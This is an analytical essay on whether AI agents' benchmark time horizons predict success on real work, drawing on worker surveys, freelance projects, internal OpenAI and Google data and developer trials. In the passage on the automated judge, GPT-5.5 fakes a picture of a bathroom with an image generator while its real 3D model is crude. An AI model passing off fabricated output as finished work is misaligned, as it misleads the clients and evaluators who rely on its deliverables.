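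## Does task length predict success in other kinds of work?

Timing people on more benchmarks would give useful time horizons only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes the task 60% of the time. A similar task with 20 steps takes a person about twice as long, and the agent completes it only 36% of the time. But a task can also take a person twice as long because it has twice as many pages to read. If the agent finds the right page either way, the extra reading doesn't lower its chances of success.

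The slope β measures how strongly task length predicts success. At METR's usual slope of 0.86, making a task ten times as long lowers an agent's log-odds of success by 1.98. With a slope of zero, the agent would succeed equally often at every length, so it would have no time horizon.

### METR's look at nine other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. METR ran almost no new experiments. It combined published scores with whatever human times it could find or estimate, and some of those were rough:

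| Benchmark | Type of work | Source of human times | Were longer tasks harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | A researcher's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes | Yes, very clearly |
| Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | An assumed division of a three-hour exam | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert science questions | Two experts' times per question | Only for weaker models |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | One researcher's times on 28 questions | Assumed |
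| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks | Assumed |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations | Assumed |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between driver interventions | Assumed |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | Barely |

Where METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it couldn't estimate how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so it assumed the same slope as in its own suite. For driving, it assumed that a car is equally likely to need help in every minute of a trip. The benchmarks where METR could measure a clear relationship between task length and success were in programming and mathematics, which are close to the work in its original suite.

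In early 2025, the leading models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on programming, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. Epoch AI reports that people completed about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best agents completed a little over 40%. The benchmark's creators had found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of the failures they sampled. An agent that can't click reliably will fail short tasks too, so a very short horizon may reflect one missing skill more than an inability to sustain long work.

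These levels are now history. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark.

Horizons grew in every domain that METR could measure. They doubled every two to six months in programming, mathematics and science questions, and at a similar rate in computer use, but only about every 20 months in driving. METR warns that each figure is noisy and that the trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths. It also had little data on domains with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether they usually catch up.

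METR judged the relationship between video length and success too weak to support a time horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR tested this with GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions that records how much of each video a viewer needs. Doubling the relevant footage lowered success by only 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video requires about as many steps as one about a short video. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer, since people can skip through videos.

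METR discarded a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the time a task takes humans lowered the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. That threshold is equivalent to a drop of 0.83 for a task ten times as long.

Price predicted success no better than video length did. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relationship to whether o1 could do it. This surprised METR because the work resembles METR's own tasks.

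### Sixty thousand ratings by experienced workers

The nine benchmarks leave out most occupations. METR notes that they barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, covers far more of the labor market. It starts from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation.

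GPT-4 first picked the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do it. For each example, five of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote an answer of up to 700 words.

The judges had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that an example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated the five answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, with 60,845 ratings. The median task took 2.75 hours, and four-fifths took between half an hour and 25 hours.

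Workers accepted 60% of the answers. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of acceptance by only 0.27. The fitted acceptance rate falls from 65% for half-hour tasks to 54% for 25-hour tasks. With the slope METR found between task length and success, the same 50-fold increase could lower an agent's success rate from 84% to 16%.

The slope differed between types of work, but none was close to METR's:

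| Job family | Answers accepted | Drop in log-odds for a tenfold longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Legal | 49.8% | Not distinguishable from zero |

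Eleven of the 22 job families had no statistically significant slope. Some of those had only a few hundred ratings, but healthcare practitioners had more than 5,000.

Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways AI could improve. If success falls sharply as tasks get longer, progress comes in "crashing waves", where agents fail at tasks of a given length until, within a short time, they succeed at most of them. If success falls only gradually, progress is a "rising tide" that lifts success on short and long tasks together. Their data look like the rising tide. The leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, with similar gains at other lengths.

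They also offer a possible explanation of the slope. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step in a chain goes right. The slope is steep if the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, and flat if longer tasks have only slightly longer chains. If METR's tasks are of the first kind and models are equally consistent in both datasets, a survey task that takes ten times as long as another would have a chain only about 1.4 times as long. The extra time would go mostly into reading, typing, independent pieces of work and the like.

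### What a flat slope does to a horizon

The horizon formula divides by the slope, so when the slope is small, tiny differences in success become huge differences in length.

| Slope used | Drop in log-odds for a tenfold longer task | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Effect of one more percentage point of success on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | 1.98 | 5 | +5% |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.83 | 47 | +12% |
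| Mertens and colleagues | 0.27 | 136,000 | +41% |

Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% takes a 1.39 increase in log-odds. If log-odds change by 0.27 for each tenfold change in task length, the 50% time horizon is about 136,000 (10^5.13) times as long as the 80% horizon. In METR's original data, it was four to six times as long.

The fitted curve for all 41 models reaches 50% acceptance at a task length of about 100 hours and 80% at under three seconds. Both figures describe the same models on the same work, but a reader who saw only the first might expect AI to handle projects of two and a half working weeks, and one who saw only the second might think it useless.

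The 50% horizon also depends heavily on the quality standard. It falls from 100 hours to 2.6 hours if an answer must be as good as an average worker's (a rating of at least 8), and to about a fifth of a second if the answer must be better than that (a rating of 9). The corresponding acceptance rates, 60%, 50% and 27%, are much easier to interpret.

The doubling time has the same problem. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months for the leading models, shorter than METR's 131 days for models released since 2023. For the leading models, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.093, and each year of progress raises them by 0.41. Dividing the first number by the second gives the doubling time of 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. If task length had the same effect as in METR's data, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 17 months.

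So the shorter doubling time doesn't mean faster progress. At a gain of 0.41 a year, success on a given task would take nearly seven years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with about 20 months at METR's slope and a 131-day doubling time. Mertens and colleagues make a similar point about flat curves and prefer to report success rates. They project that if progress continues at the same pace, the leading models will produce acceptable answers to 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030, depending on task length.

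### Is the slope really that flat?

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their slope might differ from METR's. One is that METR's suite, unlike theirs, includes tasks of a few seconds that almost every model passes. But when they refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. (Their 1.08 is lower than the 1.98 used above, probably because they fitted a single curve to models as different as GPT-2 and o3.) METR's curve is also nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, but most of the survey's tasks are longer than that.

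The survey's slope stayed shallow after allowing for differences between models, changing only from 0.27 to 0.25, and with few exceptions the curves for individual models weren't much steeper. The result therefore isn't explained by fitting one curve to many models, which can make a slope look too shallow. Allowing for differences between occupations flattened the slope further, to 0.17.

Errors in the human times are a more serious concern. If workers' estimates are noisy, some tasks recorded as very long are really much shorter, which hides part of the effect of length. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting with METR's slope of 1.08 and adding random errors to their own recorded times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, an error they consider implausibly large.

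That simulation treats the recorded times as correct before it adds the errors. If they already contain errors, the true times vary less than the recorded ones, and smaller errors would flatten the slope by the same amount. A median error of about a factor of 2.4 would reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27, by a rough calculation from the spread of recorded times. METR's estimates of task length have a median error of about a factor of 2.1, since 80% are within a factor of four. The workers' estimates could easily be worse, because the workers were judging a short description of a task that nobody had done.

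Noise could therefore explain much more of the difference than the simulation suggests. But with errors like those in METR's estimates, the true slope would be about 0.54, still only about a quarter of METR's usual slope for individual models. At that slope, the 50% horizon would be about 360 times as long as the 80% horizon.

Leniency among workers would raise the acceptance rate but wouldn't by itself make the slope flat. The slope was just as flat when the required rating was 8 (0.26), and flatter when it was 9 (0.21). Careless ratings are also an unlikely cause. The researchers discarded about 43% of their initial data because of quality problems, and among the remaining workers, the slope was the same for those who had failed an attention check and those who hadn't.

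A stricter rating scale can't correct for mistakes that workers miss, though. The workers read each answer but didn't put it into practice. A plan for a week-long project may read well but contain an error that would show up only on the third day. If such errors are more common in longer tasks, the true slope is steeper than the measured one.

How the researchers built the tasks could matter most. An accountant may spend much of the time on a budget getting figures from other departments. If the example supplies those figures, the model skips that work, but the worker's time estimate may still include it. Self-contained instructions can't be the whole explanation, because METR's tasks are self-contained too. But METR's agents have to carry out the work step by step on a computer, while the models in the survey only write an answer.

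The selection of tasks may flatten the slope as well. GPT-5 checked that a language model could complete each example with text alone, and the researchers replaced the examples that failed this check. A long task could get into the survey only if it fitted into a short description and a short answer, which excludes many of the long tasks that agents would find hardest. (The 700-word limit could also have hurt models on long tasks, which would make the slope steeper, but most answers were well below it.)

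The type of occupation can't be the main reason for the difference from METR. If software work had a steep slope wherever it was measured, the computer and mathematical occupations should stand out in the survey, but their slope was only 0.29. The format of the tasks and the quality of the human times are more likely causes, though the survey data aren't enough to separate their effects.

### Paid freelance projects

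*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these weaknesses. Agents have to produce finished work, such as 3D models, videos, floor plans and web applications, and the human times come from the people who did the original projects. The index contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average time was 28.9 hours, because some projects took more than 100.

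The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that a majority of evaluators accept. Individual evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy because almost all of the early work was very poor. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Of the deliverables from 2025, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files.

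In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the same update. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Better models account for only part of this growth. For the July update, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes make the scores a better measure of what agents can do now, but they also make it harder to tell how fast the models alone improved.

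Scores predicted from METR's horizons are much higher than the actual scores. The predictions in the table come from applying the horizon formula, with a slope of 0.86, to a project of the median length.

| Model | METR-style horizon | Predicted success at 11.5 hours | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 27% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 51% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | 74% | about 21% |

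The type of work and the stricter standard probably explain these gaps better than missing context does. Agents have to handle images, sound and 3D objects, and a human evaluator has to judge their work at least as good as a professional's. Freelancers usually know little about the client's organization, much like the outsiders whose times METR uses. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and checked that the brief and files contained enough information.

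That standard requires human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so its error was mostly in the absolute scores.

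The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. It concluded that time horizons don't suit this benchmark. The agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. They took only minutes on other work that takes people hours, including some digital art and programming.

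Fable 5 completed only about 38 of the 240 projects, so its slope is uncertain. If the best estimate is zero, the 95% margin is roughly ±0.6 per tenfold increase in length, which rules out METR's 1.98 but not the survey's 0.27. The two datasets agree despite having different weaknesses, so the flat slope is less likely to be a result of short written answers or workers' guesses about time.

The projects mix many types of work, which could hide a relationship between length and success within each type. For example, if the short projects were mostly audio editing and the long ones mostly programming, agents' strength in programming could offset the extra length. A horizon might then still be useful for programming projects alone. With only 240 projects in 23 categories, and few successes until recently, there hasn't been enough data to check. Fable 5.2's success rate would give about 100 successes,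 so it may now be possible to estimate separate slopes for the largest categories.

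## What do records from real workplaces show?

Freelancers are outsiders too, so even paid freelance projects are a poor test of high-context work. AI companies' internal records provide more direct evidence, because employees give agents parts of projects that the employees know well. The companies publish only summaries, so outsiders can't check the individual tasks.

OpenAI has the most detailed record. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how OpenAI measured agents' success, and a November follow-up with the same main title gives newer figures.

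### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

The data come from sessions in which members of OpenAI's research organization gave work to coding agents. OpenAI calls them all researchers, including some who build infrastructure or manage projects. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and grouped the tasks by "the estimated time a human would take", a phrase that doesn't specify whether that human already knows the project. The September analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

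The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so some details of the September analysis may no longer apply. If the new method still excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, the true success rates could be very different from the reported ones. For example, if 30% of the two-to-four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes, the true success rate in October could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. These tasks are also probably messier than average, so excluding them may skew OpenAI's data toward easily checked work, which METR's suite also favors.

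Success varied widely between types of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. If both types of task took people equally long, the horizon formula with a slope of 0.86 would give agents a horizon about 17 times as long for monitoring as for inference code. But the tasks may well differ in length, and the published rates don't separate the effect of length from the effect of the type of work.

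The 25% figure excludes tasks that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in describing it as agents failing 75% of inference coding tasks. Such corrections are common. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% unassisted rate would correspond to a total success rate of over 70%.

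In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next month, agents working without help completed only about a third of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The difference between assisted and unassisted success also helps explain how these can both be true.

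OpenAI's report also contains some evidence that agents can learn how a particular company works. OpenAI staff said agents were very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over those questions.

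This evidence is indirect but relevant, because a model can't have learned much about OpenAI's private infrastructure from public code. Agents may be able to find such knowledge in internal code, logs and documents, even if they can't learn what a team has never written down.

### Staff choose what to delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect by itself. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference coding tasks, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference coding. If monitoring grew from none of the delegated tasks to 39% of them, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%.

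Delegation may have changed to some extent. In the September report, OpenAI classified agents' text output by type of work. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. All categories had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. But agents also improved greatly on fixed-task benchmarks over the same period, so a change in delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

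Selection can also bias the level of success in either direction. Researchers who know their agents' weaknesses will keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail, which makes the success rate higher than it would be on a random sample of their work. As agents get easier to supervise, researchers in the same office may also hand over unpromising tasks they would never have given a colleague, which lowers the rate.

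The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. At that volume, researchers can tolerate many failed attempts, so a low success rate could partly reflect ambitious requests.

OpenAI could get a better sample by drawing tasks at random from its researchers' plans. Before anyone decided who should do each task, someone would estimate how long it would take, and then all of the tasks would go to agents. Researchers would lose time on tasks they would normally have done themselves, but OpenAI would learn how agents perform on its work as a whole.

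### Google's figures and Naam's comparison

Google assessed the automation of its own AI research in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end, although agents were automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to challenge forecasts based on time horizons. The 80% horizon extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times the one from internal data at OpenAI, and 41 times at Google. Naam concludes that the charts are "badly misleading" about current capabilities and future growth.

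Naam also compares the internal figures with a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading model on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal 80% horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios use the same internal figures, the estimates for the companies' own models were about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

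OpenAI's published success rates lead to a similar result. Fitting the horizon formula to October's 46% and 35%, using the geometric midpoint of each band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two bands are very little data for a fitted curve, and 16 minutes is far outside them, but an internal 80% horizon well under an hour still seems realistic.

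Two other ratios in Naam's post are larger, 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. They compare the internal horizons with the forecast in the original *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly. A large gap is evidence against that forecast, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured anything.

In *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, Schoon (2026) reported complaints that Gemini 4 did worse in real use than its benchmark scores suggested. Google stood by the model's performance. The complaints fit Naam's argument, but they are much weaker evidence than internal success rates.

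### How much of the 33-fold gap is real?

Naam estimated the longer horizons in his comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. METR didn't measure these horizons. The estimates use the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons to predict a horizon for a newer model. If that relationship changes, the predicted horizons will be wrong, and predictions for the newest models depend on the part of the range where METR has the fewest tasks.

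The 26.7-hour estimate is for the leading model of the time and is about four times the estimates for the models matched to OpenAI's and Google's data, so the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are fairer. Naam acknowledges critics' objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam also criticizes Anthropic for not publishing comparable data.

The gap also depends heavily on the success rate, and at 50% success it is at most about half as large as at 80%. Press coverage puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a 40-hour work week. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, so their internal 50% horizon was roughly three hours. The press figure is about 13 times that estimate, or 18 times the fitted horizon of 2.2 hours.

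The gap widens at 80% success because success falls more gradually with task length at OpenAI than in METR's suite. At OpenAI, the 80% time horizon (12 minutes) is about a fifteenth of the 50% horizon (three hours), compared with the usual fifth in METR's results. Errors in the estimated human times would make the decline more gradual, and may have done so in the survey of workers by Mertens and colleagues.

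Tasks that no agent could complete would have the same effect, another objection that Naam addresses. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, for example because a file is missing or the researcher abandons the idea. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. At a slope of 0.86, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of five but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, but a workplace has no reason to.

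Insiders' knowledge might explain much of the remaining difference. OpenAI may have estimated how long its own researchers would need, whereas METR's horizons are based on how long outsiders take. The ratio of 13 at 50% success is within the range of 5 to 18 that METR found for the context ratio on its own pull requests.

That match is only suggestive, because METR's range comes from four short fixes and the context ratio seems to fall as tasks get longer. If outsiders needed an extra 75 minutes to learn the project however long the task, as in the earlier illustration, the ratio would be about 7 for a 12-minute task but only 1.4 for a three-hour one, and context would explain little of the gap at 50% success. But nobody has timed outsiders on these tasks, and OpenAI's infrastructure might take them weeks to learn, which would make the ratio for three-hour tasks much higher.

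The estimates might also already be closer to the time an outsider would need. A classifier that reads a record of the session may estimate how long a capable engineer would take, without accounting for what the researcher already knows. If so, the context ratio explains none of the gap, and agents are doing much worse than METR's horizons predict. Likely causes would be vague requests, missing information and stricter standards.

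"Unassisted" also means different things in the two settings. METR writes complete instructions because nobody will be there to answer questions. A researcher at OpenAI can type one sentence and correct the agent later. The task then no longer counts as an unassisted success, even though the researcher may have expected to make that correction from the start.

Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can delegate 40-hour tasks without supervision, and METR gives similar warnings. But the 33-fold figure combines a reconstructed horizon, an unusually sensitive success rate, uncertain human times and selective delegation, so it doesn't measure how much context or messiness shortens horizons. In OpenAI's data, success in both bands also rose substantially in seven months, which is relevant to Naam's claim about future growth.

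### A randomized trial in familiar codebases

An experiment can avoid selective delegation by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the codebases averaged more than a million lines.

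Each developer listed real issues that needed work, such as bug fixes and new features. For each of the 246 issues, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and an issue took about two hours on average.

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

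Context may be part of the explanation. The slowdown was larger on issues that developers already knew well, and some developers said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and checking and cleaning up its code took time. METR also considered several other causes plausible, including the size of the codebases and developers' excessive optimism about AI, and the trial could not separate these causes.

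The result applies to tools that are now well over a year old, so METR tried to repeat the experiment. It began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR reported these estimates:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
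|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The follow-up is hard to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also lowered the pay to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept that risk.

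Randomization can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 60% of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 14%.

METR thought developers were probably getting more benefit from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it regarded its data as very weak evidence of how much more. Some developers also ran several agents at once while doing other work, so METR could no longer tell clearly how much time a single task had taken them. It set out to change the study's design for these reasons.

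### Why speed-up and autonomous success differ

A time horizon depends on how often an agent completes a task alone. Speed-up depends on how much of a person's time the agent saves. A simple model shows how the two can diverge. Suppose a developer would take time T to do a task alone. The developer first spends time w on instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking the result, which is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the developer starts again from scratch. The expected time is w + (1 − p)T, so:

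share of time saved = p − w/T

Suppose the agent's work is usable 40% of the time and needs 30 minutes of the developer's attention. An outsider who would take two hours alone saves 15% of that time on average. An insider who would take only 24 minutes alone (a context ratio of 5) spends 85% longer with the agent. The agent is equally likely to succeed for both, but the insider has much less time to save.

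This model can easily produce a 19% slowdown at different success rates. On a two-hour task, the slowdown would require 35 minutes of overhead if the agent's work were usable 10% of the time. It would require 66 minutes if the work were usable 36% of the time, which is the success rate METR's formula predicts for tasks twice as long as an agent's horizon. The slowdown therefore isn't enough to determine the agents' horizon on those projects.

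The model can also understate the benefit of a failed attempt, because developers don't always start over after one. For example, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions that passed the tests but weren't mergeable needed an average of 26 minutes of repair. A developer who can make such repairs may save time even when the agent's unassisted success rate is zero.

Running agents in the background reduces w to the time a person spends giving instructions and checking work. In October, the success rate at OpenAI for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. At that rate, a researcher who spends 30 minutes of attention on a six-hour task saves 27% of the time on average, even though the agent usually fails.

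OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months. Others complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so enthusiasm and spending are not good evidence of the actual speed-up.

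Saving time on individual tasks need not speed up the whole organization by the same amount. If agents made half of the work three times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would be only 1.5 times as fast. In its September report, OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Google's two findings are therefore compatible, since a company can automate parts of its research without speeding it up much overall.

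Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The 26% is a share of all the company's AI research and development work, weighted by human working time, and is based partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% covers only delegated tasks of a certain length, so the two percentages don't show which company's agents are better.

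In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on clearly defined tasks as they had historically, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Even if METR's explanation is correct, agents may still be unable to complete a typical Anthropic project on their own.

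### Very long projects that agents have finished

Some finished projects are far longer than any published horizon. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes porting about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.)

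If a person could port 500 lines a day, the project would take 1,070 working days, or more than four years. According to METR's formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should have about a 1% chance of completing a task that long. Either the formula fails badly for such projects or the port wasn't really one long task.

A port is unusually easy to divide into parts. The existing code specifies in detail what each part of the new version must do, so an agent can translate one part without knowing why a developer designed it that way. In this respect, a port resembles the thousand one-hour mathematics problems in METR's comparison. Parts of a program depend on one another more than those problems do, but the old version already defines how they fit together.

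Tests make this division much more useful. Suppose the port were split into 1,070 pieces that would each take a person an eight-hour day. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on about 80% of tasks that long, so one attempt at each piece would leave about 214 faulty pieces. Without tests, nobody would know which ones they were. If tests caught every fault and each new attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, up to five attempts per piece would leave less than one faulty piece on average.

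Attempts aren't independent in practice, and no set of tests catches every fault. But a failed test gives the agent new information, and an engineer can step in when the agent gets stuck. Bun's tests were especially suitable because most of them are JavaScript or TypeScript programs that check what Bun does when it runs such code, so they can test a Rust version as well as a Zig one.

The port therefore had a detailed specification, extensive automatic feedback and a supervisor with expert knowledge. Years of human work had gone into the code and tests before Claude started. Claude already had much of the context that agents usually lack, in a form it could use.

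GitHub's rebuild of the software behind its Copilot agent took longer and involved more human work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with the support of a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That estimate suggests a very large speed-up, but the agents didn't work autonomously, because an insider directed them for months.

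Companies are also more likely to publicize a successful rewrite than one they abandoned, so we can't estimate a success rate from these cases. They do show that agents with a 40-hour horizon can help finish larger projects. To find out how much the existing code and tests contributed, developers could have agents rebuild parts of a program with and without access to them, then run the same hidden tests on both versions.

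## Do growth rates carry over even where levels do not?

Missing context, messiness and strict reviewers may all shorten agents' horizons on real work, but horizons could still grow as fast there as on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues have used this point to defend their trend from the start, arguing that even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten, it will take less than ten years for agents to do much of the software work that now takes people days or weeks.

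### What a constant penalty does

Suppose real work divides every agent's horizon h by the same number, k. The logarithm of h/k is ln h − ln k, so on METR's logarithmic plot every point moves down by the same distance. The trend line keeps its slope, and the doubling time D stays the same. Agents just reach each milestone later, by the time their horizons take to grow k-fold:

delay = D × log₂ k

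A tenfold penalty on real work equals log₂ 10, or 3.32, doublings, which is a delay of about 12 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. An agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a four-hour horizon on real work, and agents would reach 40 hours on real work about a year later.

| Penalty | Delay if D is 3.6 months | If D is 131 days | If D is 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 months | 7 months | 11 months |
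| 10-fold | 12 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 33-fold | 18 months | 22 months | 34 months |

If the penalty is constant, even the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI means a delay of only a year and a half at the current pace. But the delay depends on future growth. If horizons went back to doubling every 207 days, a tenfold penalty would mean a delay of nearly two years.

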